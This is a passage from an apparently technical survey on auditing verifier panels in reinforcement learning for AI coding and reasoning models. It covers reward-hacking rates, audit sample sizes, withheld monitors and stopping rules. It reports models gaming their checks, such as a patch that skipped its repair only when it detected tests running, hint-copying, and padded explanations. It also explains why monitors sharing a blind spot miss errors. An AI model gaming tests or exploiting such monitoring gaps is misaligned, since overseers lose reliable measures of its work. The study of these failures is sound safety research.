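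Another approach is to attack the tests deliberately. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked a language model to write patches that would pass the tests without solving the problem, then compared their behaviour with the reference patch's. When Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the patches, 11 of 49 tasks (22.4%) had tests that passed a patch that behaved differently from the reference. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, this share averaged 57.8% over three runs. One of the passing patches left out the repair only when it detected that the tests were running.

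An earlier version of the paper reported 28.6% for Sonnet 4, and Gupta and Joshi still cite a figure close to it. Rajan lowered the rate because three of the supposedly vulnerable tasks had accepted only the reference solution. A patch that behaves differently from the reference solution may also be a valid alternative. If only differences on inputs mentioned in the task description are counted, the rates are 8.2% for Sonnet 4 and 21.8% for Sonnet 5.5. The 49 tasks come from only two of the benchmark's 12 software projects.

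Such attacks measure what a test suite would accept, not the share of real submissions that are wrong. Rajan also examined 1,344 passing patches by leading models on DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, and confirmed only 12 (0.9%) as wrong. For each confirmation, Rajan required a difference in behaviour on a stated requirement and the agreement of three model reviews. TestJack, an audit method that generates extra tests and keeps those that the reference solution passes, refuted 43.5% of passing runs on the same benchmark. The two audits covered different models and runs, and Rajan describes the 0.9% as a lower bound, but either figure alone would be very misleading.

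Changing benchmarks has not solved the problem. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew its endorsement after finding that about 30% of the tasks were flawed, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. The maintainers repaired or retired 480 of the benchmark's 731 tasks, but Rajan found that 23 of 100 sampled tasks in the new version accepted a wrong patch.

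### Which figure to use

A developer who claims that a system can do something should report the lower end of the interval, 50% in the 100-task example, so that the claim does not rest on disputed successes and the system gains nothing by turning failures into disputes. If the verifiers may share false acceptances, the developer should lower the figure further by an estimate of how many agreed passes are wrong.

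An evaluator trying to rule out a dangerous capability should use the upper end of the range, which counts contested results as successes. Suppose a company has promised extra safeguards for any system that can complete 60% of a set of hazardous tasks, and the verifiers agree that a system completed 50% but disagree about another 20%. If the company counted the contested results as failures, it would report 50% and release the system without the safeguards, although the system might have completed 70%. The evaluator should also search the agreed failures for work that was correct in substance but was rejected over a name or a format, since the upper end leaves out such cases.

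METR's standard rule gives a cautious estimate of what GPT-5.6 Sol can achieve honestly, but that estimate may understate how dangerous the model is. A cautious estimate of danger would use the figure above 270 hours, which is too unreliable. METR concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and development, but it based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. If the concern is that a model will get around restrictions, a run in which it extracted a hidden answer is direct evidence that it can, whatever the run implies about the original task.

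Ranking systems is harder, because the order can depend on how contested results are scored. Suppose a second system has 55 agreed passes, 45 agreed failures and no contested results. It beats the first system 55% to 50% if contested results count as failures, but loses 55% to 62.5% if the evaluator drops them. An evaluator can safely rank one system above another if the lower end of its range exceeds the upper end of the other's. Otherwise, the evaluator should check contested results until the order no longer depends on how the rest are scored. If there is no money for that, the best default is to count contested results as failures for every system, although this penalises systems whose correct solutions are unusual.

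Errors that shift every score by a similar amount distort comparisons less than they distort the scores themselves. METR uses only people's successful attempts to estimate how long a task takes them. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) took failed attempts into account, which raised the models' time horizons by 28% to 47% but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. On SWE-bench Verified, the leading system fell to fifth, so the rejected patches must have been spread less evenly across systems.

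### What to disclose

A headline figure for the 100-task example could be "50% to 70%, with 20% contested". The report behind it should also give:

- the name and version of each verifier, the evidence and reference answers it used, and whether the developers had trained or selected the system against it;
- the voting rule, the treatment of contested results, and whether the evaluator fixed both before seeing any scores;
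- the number of agreed passes, agreed failures and contested results for each system, with a breakdown by which verifiers accepted;
- the number of missing verdicts and excluded tasks, with reasons;
- who reviewed contested results, by what criterion, and how many they decided each way;
- the error rates of each verifier and of the whole panel, and the outputs on which the evaluator measured them.

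Readers can use the vote counts to calculate the score under whichever rule suits their purpose. They need the error rates to judge whether to trust the results the verifiers agreed on.

*SWEeper-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of 200 web applications with known bugs, sets a good example for publishing error rates. It reports how often its automatic verifiers passed each application before and after the official repair, with the variation over three runs. The two verifiers passed 0.2% and 0.8% of the buggy versions when they tested for the bug, and both passed 99.8% of the repaired ones. However, untouched bugs are obvious failures, so these figures probably understate the false acceptance rate on agents' work.

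A report that includes the results of an attack on its verifiers should name the attacking model and give results from repeated runs, as Rajan recommends, because the attack's success rate depends heavily on which model writes the patches.

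## Auditing what the whole panel accepts

When verifiers disagree, the designer knows which outputs to check, but under a unanimity rule, every wrong output that earns reward has been accepted unanimously. In the coding example with the 3% blind spot, the panel accepts 196 attempts, of which 24 (12%) are wrong, and the votes on these 24 look exactly like the votes on the rest. To find them, the designer needs an audit, which checks a sample of the accepted outputs with a more trusted but more resource-intensive method.

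### What the training record cannot reveal

Watching the training run closely is not enough to replace an audit. Moya and colleagues show why by comparing two hypothetical runs with the same tasks, starting model, verifier, algorithm and random draws. Every output that the verifier accepts is correct in the first run, but some accepted outputs are wrong in the second.

Both models therefore produce the same first outputs and receive the same rewards, so the algorithm updates both in the same way. This repeats at every step until training ends, and the two runs leave identical records of prompts, outputs, rewards, gradients and parameters. An alarm computed from the record goes off in both runs or in neither, so its chance of catching the errors equals its chance of a false alarm.

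Even when some accepted outputs are known to be wrong, the record does not show which ones. Any division of the accepted outputs into correct and wrong fits the record as well as the opposite division does, and a monitor that labels an output correctly under one division labels it wrongly under the other. For the same reason, no adjustment based only on the record is guaranteed to make accepted errors rarer without also making correct outputs rarer. The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model has this limitation too, because it limits how far the model moves but not in which direction.

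The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds no matter what is true of the accepted outputs, but some monitors may still work. For example, a person who reads a transcript and sees the model overwrite the test function knows something about the task that the rewards do not contain, and this knowledge rules out some of the possibilities the proof depends on.

The argument also applies to a panel with a fixed voting rule, because such a panel is one verifier built from several parts. Recording each member's vote does not help with unanimous acceptances, since the votes on all of them are the same. Scores contain more detail than votes, but Afrin and Shihab proved that even scores cannot reveal an error common to all the judges.

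Moya and colleagues assume that the verifier never rejects a correct output. If a unanimous panel met this assumption, its members would all accept every correct output, so a single dissent would prove an output wrong. The panel in the coding example rejects 29 of the 200 correct attempts, so it does not meet the assumption. The impossibility result still holds, because allowing false rejections only adds to the possibilities that fit the record.

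### Feeding audits back into training

An audit supplies the missing information, and Moya and colleagues use it to correct the training itself. Let g be the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters raises the acceptance rate fastest, and h the direction that raises the rate of accepted errors fastest. Ordinary training follows g. Subtracting a multiple of h would make errors rarer, but it could also make correct outputs rarer, because the same parameters produce both. Moya and colleagues therefore remove the part of h that points along g, and the update becomes

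g − λ · [h − (g·h / g·g) · g],

where λ sets the strength of the correction. The term in square brackets is at right angles to g, so for small steps the correction does not change how fast acceptance grows. If the verifier rejects nothing correct, whatever probability the correction takes from accepted errors goes to correct outputs.

This last guarantee weakens if the panel rejects some correct solutions. The model may then abandon correct solutions of that kind, so the total number of correct outputs can fall even while accepted errors become rarer.

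The designer can audit a random sample of acceptances instead of all of them. If each acceptance has a one-in-four chance of an audit, counting every error found four times gives the right direction on average, though with more noise. But every acceptance must have some chance of being audited. In a small experiment, a neural network chose among fixed responses, and the correction used a fixed set of audited responses. Errors remained common when that set covered few of them.

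Moya and colleagues also tested the correction on a 0.5-billion-parameter language model. The model had to replace each of six digits with two others according to a rule, and the faulty verifier checked only the last two of the twelve resulting digits. Each prompt contained a hint with those two digits right and the others wrong, so copying the hint earned full reward. Training lasted 20 rounds and used 320 outputs. The table shows results on new prompts, averaged over five runs. The last column gives the accuracy when the correction subtracts h without removing anything from it.

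| Training | Accepted | Correct | Correct, simple subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 30.5% | |
| Faulty verifier alone | 99.4% | 2.2% | |
| Every acceptance audited | 98.9% | 97.2% | 98.4% |
| Half audited | 99.1% | 93.9% | 97.2% |
| A quarter audited | 99.5% | 95.2% | 96.1% |

Auditing a quarter of acceptances took 72 audits per run, compared with 293 for auditing them all. The simple subtraction eventually performed about as well as the full method, but took longer to reach that level.

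This result is more encouraging than that of Egashira and colleagues, who had to use their exact checker on every second step to prevent collapse, but the tasks and methods differ too much for a fair comparison. The model here had one obvious exploit to unlearn, and the audits were always right. Audits that change the update become part of the reward signal, so a designer who uses them this way needs separate audits to measure how well the panel is working.

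### How many acceptances to audit

If a share e of the panel's acceptances is wrong, the chance that m random audits find at least one error is

1 − (1 − e)^m.

In the coding example, e is about 0.5% if the three verifiers err independently and 12.4% with the blind spot. When all m audits come back clean, the designer can say with 95% confidence that e is below

1 − 0.05^(1/m),

which is close to 3/m unless m is small. Both formulas assume that the sample is random and the auditor never errs.

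| Acceptances audited | Chance of finding an error, independent verifiers | Chance of finding an error, blind spot | Upper limit on the error share after a clean audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 73% | 26% |
| 50 | 21% | 99.9% | 5.8% |
| 100 | 37% | over 99.9% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 75% | nearly 100% | 1.0% |

Fifty audits are therefore enough to find a blind spot of this size, but they give only a rough estimate of how large it is. The designer would expect to find about six errors, and six out of 50 is compatible with any error share from about 5% to 24%. Showing that the share is below 1% takes about 300 audits that find no errors.

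These 300 audits are of accepted outputs, whereas the 300 labelled outputs needed to bound the joint false acceptance rate below 1% were all wrong. Auditing acceptances uses labels more efficiently here. If 1% of acceptances are wrong, the panel accepts fewer than two wrong attempts per 1,000, a joint rate of about 0.2%. Demonstrating that rate directly would take about 1,400 wrong attempts.

The share of acceptances that are wrong also depends on how hard the tasks are. With the same panel and blind spot, it rises from 12% to 63% when the agent's success rate falls from 20% of attempts to 2%. It is 100% on tasks the agent cannot solve. An average over all tasks can hide this, so the designer should audit hard tasks more heavily, especially those the agent has only just begun to pass, and weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling. The sample should also cover many tasks. Several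 attempts at one task often contain the same mistake, so auditing fifty acceptances from five tasks may be little more informative than auditing one from each.

### Auditing the panel before training

A designer can also audit the verifiers before training begins. In the experiment on explaining access-control decisions, Arunkumar and colleagues wrote six kinds of explanation for each of 60 decisions. Some were faithful, and others left out relevant facts, cited every available fact, cited only irrelevant facts, gave no reasons or stated the wrong decision. A program computed each explanation's true reward.

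They then calculated two numbers for every verifier. The selection error is the share of pairs in which the verifier gives the worse explanation the higher score, with ties counted as half. The signed gap is the average amount by which the verifier's score exceeds the true reward, so it is positive for an optimistic verifier and negative for a pessimistic one. For each of five verifiers, the table shows both numbers and the true reward that a 4-billion-parameter model reached after training against that verifier, starting from 0.731. Paired values come from two runs.

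| Verifier | Selection error | Signed gap | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Rewards citing enough facts | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Checks only the decision | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.714 |
| Misreads 15% of citations at random | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Language model as judge | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.865 |

Training with the verifier that rewards citing enough facts produced the padded explanations mentioned earlier, which it scored at 0.940 in the first run. The verifier that checks only the decision soon gave every output full marks, so the model learned nothing in 137 of 150 training steps. The random misreadings did about as much total harm as the padding, but they distorted every update, while the optimistic verifier influenced only 55% to 66% of updates and so did more damage per misleading update.

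The audit also found few wrong rankings by the judge and a slightly pessimistic gap, and the judge did no measurable harm in the one run that used it. Arunkumar and colleagues had expected the model to exploit the judge, because it gave the untrained model's explanations an average score of 0.884 when the true reward was 0.731.

Arunkumar and colleagues fitted a formula for the damage, which they defined as the true reward lost compared with training on the exact verifier:

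damage ≈ β · (selection error) · (share of steps that teach the model anything).

In the original experiments, β was 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. The experiments were repeated with different software, two model families and several numerical settings. The optimistic verifier did damage in all ten repetitions, by more than two standard errors in seven, and β was again higher for optimistic verifiers. But the damage was only 0.02 to 0.10, compared with about 0.22 originally, and both values of β fell by more than two thirds. The number of trainable parameters, the numerical precision and the amount of training did not explain the difference. A designer therefore cannot use the fitted formula to decide how much damage to tolerate.

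The sign of the average gap can be especially misleading for a unanimous panel. On a test set with equal numbers of correct and wrong attempts, a single verifier in the coding example has an average gap of +0.025. The unanimous panel with the blind spot has a gap of −0.056, because its false rejections outnumber its false acceptances. An attempt in the blind spot earns full reward every time, even though the negative gap would class the panel as pessimistic and fairly safe. Arunkumar and colleagues conclude that models exploit optimism about behaviour they can reach, and an average over all outputs can hide such optimism. The designer should therefore compute the gap separately for each suspected exploit.

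An overall score can also hide the damage after training. In tests on real access policies, the model trained to pad its explanations had the highest combined score for precision and recall, 0.779, compared with 0.740 and 0.745 for the models trained on the exact reward, though the differences were within the margin of error. The padding showed only in the separate figures for precision and recall, because the model cited 96.5% of the relevant facts along with many irrelevant ones. Auditors should therefore record what is wrong with an output as well as whether it passes.

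### Challenging answers that every attempt agrees on

If the auditor is itself a language model, it has to look for mistakes that nobody has pointed out. *VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem with attempts instead of verifiers. A model made ten attempts at each of several hundred office tasks, such as writing a report from a folder of files, and then had to check the results without reference answers. On tasks from banking, consulting and law, when all ten attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 agreed on a value, that value was wrong 34% of the time.

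Their system gives the checking model the source files, tools and written advice on common mistakes, and divides the work between two roles. A resolver investigates points where the attempts differ, and a challenger investigates points where they agree. The challenger recalculates figures from the raw data, compares labels with the sources and looks for requirements that every attempt missed. In one example, all the attempts report revenue in dollars, and the challenger finds from the source that the currency is euros.

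Using the challenger's findings to choose and revise an answer raised Opus's average across five benchmarks from 49.6 points for a single attempt to 52.6. Using the resolver's findings raised it to 54.3, and using both raised it to 56.1. The gain depended on revision, because when all ten attempts gave the same answer, choosing the best of them raised the score by only 0.6 points. The challenger never overturned a claim that all the attempts had right.

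But many shared errors survived. In about 70% of these cases, the challenger had checked a correct intermediate result, and the error was in a later step. Zhang and colleagues observe that the checker tends to stop where the attempts stopped. They then let the model rewrite its advice using graded failures from other tasks. In separate runs on two benchmarks, the new advice included a warning against treating a recalculation that matches the attempts as confirmation. This lesson came from an outside grader who knew the answers, as one would expect from the argument by Moya and colleagues.

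The 34% comes from ten attempts by one model, so it does not apply to a panel of different verifiers. The way the challenger failed is still relevant, because an auditor who repeats the panel's checks will probably miss what the panel missed. In the coding example, the auditor should start from the finished program and what its users need, and try inputs that neither test suite contains, such as empty or very large files.

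### When the auditor shares the blind spot

An auditor who misses errors at random does limited harm. If the auditor overlooks half of all errors, 50 audits of the panel with the blind spot still find at least one error 96% of the time.

If the auditor also accepts everything in the blind spot, it can find only the errors outside it, which make up 0.15% of acceptances. Fifty audits then have a 7% chance of finding an error. The designer would have a 64% chance of seeing 300 clean audits and concluding that fewer than 1% of acceptances are wrong, when the real share is 12%. More audits by the same auditor would only make this false conclusion look more certain.

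The designer can test the auditor by mixing known wrong outputs into the sample, preferably from an exploit discovered by other means. This shows whether the auditor can detect errors of that kind, but it cannot reveal a blind spot that nobody has discovered. A second auditor who uses a different method offers some protection against such blind spots. Afrin and Shihab also recommend using different methods when estimating common error from scores, for instance by pairing an exact check with a separate judge. For the coding agent, one auditor could run the program under realistic conditions while another compares the code with the user's request.

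Auditors also raise false alarms. An auditor who wrongly flags 1% of correct outputs has a 39% chance of flagging at least one in a sample of 50. This is higher than the 21% chance of finding a real error when the verifiers are independent, so a second person should confirm each reported error before the designer acts on it.

### Monitoring a training run

Audits by people are slow, so the designer should also keep one verifier out of training, where it can't affect the reward, and record how often it rejects outputs the panel accepts. The exact program in the access-control experiment had this role, scoring every output while the model trained on something else. GPT-4o had the same role in the study by Huang and colleagues.

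The next table shows what the designer of the coding panel would see in three situations. At the start, the agent solves 200 of 1,000 attempts. In the second row, it has learned to solve 655. In the last row, it still solves only 200, but half of its wrong attempts fall in the blind spot. The table gives results for two versions of the withheld verifier, both with the usual error rates: one whose errors are independent of the panel's and one with the same blind spot.

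| Situation | Accepted by the panel | Contested | Acceptances rejected by an independent withheld verifier | Acceptances rejected by a withheld verifier with the blind spot | Acceptances that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 18% | 16% | 4.5% | 12% |
| Real improvement | 57% | 16% | 7% | 4.9% | 2% |
| Gaming | 57% | 11% | 65% | 1.5% | 70% |

The acceptance rate is the same in the last two rows, so a designer cannot tell improvement from gaming by a rising reward. The contested share falls in both rows, but it falls further when the agent is gaming the panel. A designer who took fewer disputes as a sign of health would therefore judge the gaming agent to be the better one. A rising contested share is also ambiguous, because the agent may have learned to fool some of the verifiers, one of the verifiers may have broken down, or the agent may be writing correct but unusual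 programs.

An independent withheld verifier clearly distinguishes the last two rows, but its rejections don't prove gaming because it also rejects 5% of correct work. A withheld verifier that shares the panel's blind spot rejects fewer of the panel's acceptances as gaming spreads. The designer should track audited accuracy alongside the contested share and the withheld verifier's verdicts, and order an extra audit when any of them changes sharply.

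Changes in the outputs can give an early warning if the designer monitors the right features. In the access-control experiment, the number of cited facts left its normal range within the first third of training, but the length of the explanations stayed normal, so a designer who monitored only length would have missed the padding.

A verifier withheld from the panel cannot block errors. If only one available verifier can detect errors in a known blind spot, the designer should include it in the panel and either withhold a different one or rely on audits. A withheld verifier also loses its independence if the designer repeatedly uses it to choose between checkpoints or adjust the panel. This slowly optimises against the verifier, and may select a model whose errors it happens to miss.

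### Deciding in advance when to stop

A clean audit applies only to the model that produced the outputs. Suppose 0.5% of acceptances are wrong at the start and each round of training doubles the odds that an acceptance is wrong. The share of wrong acceptances reaches 14% after five rounds and 56% after eight. The designer should audit a fresh random sample of accepted outputs at regular intervals, and sooner if the acceptance rate jumps.

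The designer should also decide before training how many errors will stop the run, because explaining away each error as an exception is tempting once the reward is rising and the computation is paid for. None of the studies described here tested a stopping rule against gaming, but the binomial formula shows the trade-off. The table assumes audits of 50 acceptances each and a constant error share throughout the run.

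| Errors in 50 audits that stop the run | Chance of stopping at the first audit, blind spot | Chance of stopping within ten audits, independent verifiers |
|---|---|---|
| One | 99.9% | 90% |
| Two | 99% | 21% |
| Three | 96% | 2% |

Stopping at the first error would halt almost every long run, even with a good panel. Requiring three errors avoids nearly all of these needless stops and still catches the blind spot at the first audit 96% of the time. The rule is less sensitive to smaller problems, so a single error should also stop the run if the agent could easily repeat it on other tasks. An example is a program that detects when the tests are running, which is more alarming than three unrelated errors.

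Some stopping rules can be automatic. Arunkumar and colleagues aborted a run if the model produced the same text for every attempt in a group, and halted it after 25 identical groups in a row. Such rules detect a run that has stopped learning, but not a model that is successfully gaming its verifier.

The plan should also specify what happens after a stop. The designer should search previously rewarded outputs for the same exploit to find when it became common. Training can then resume from a checkpoint before that point, with a repaired panel and a new audit sample. Continuing from the latest checkpoint would keep any habits that rewarding the exploit had reinforced.
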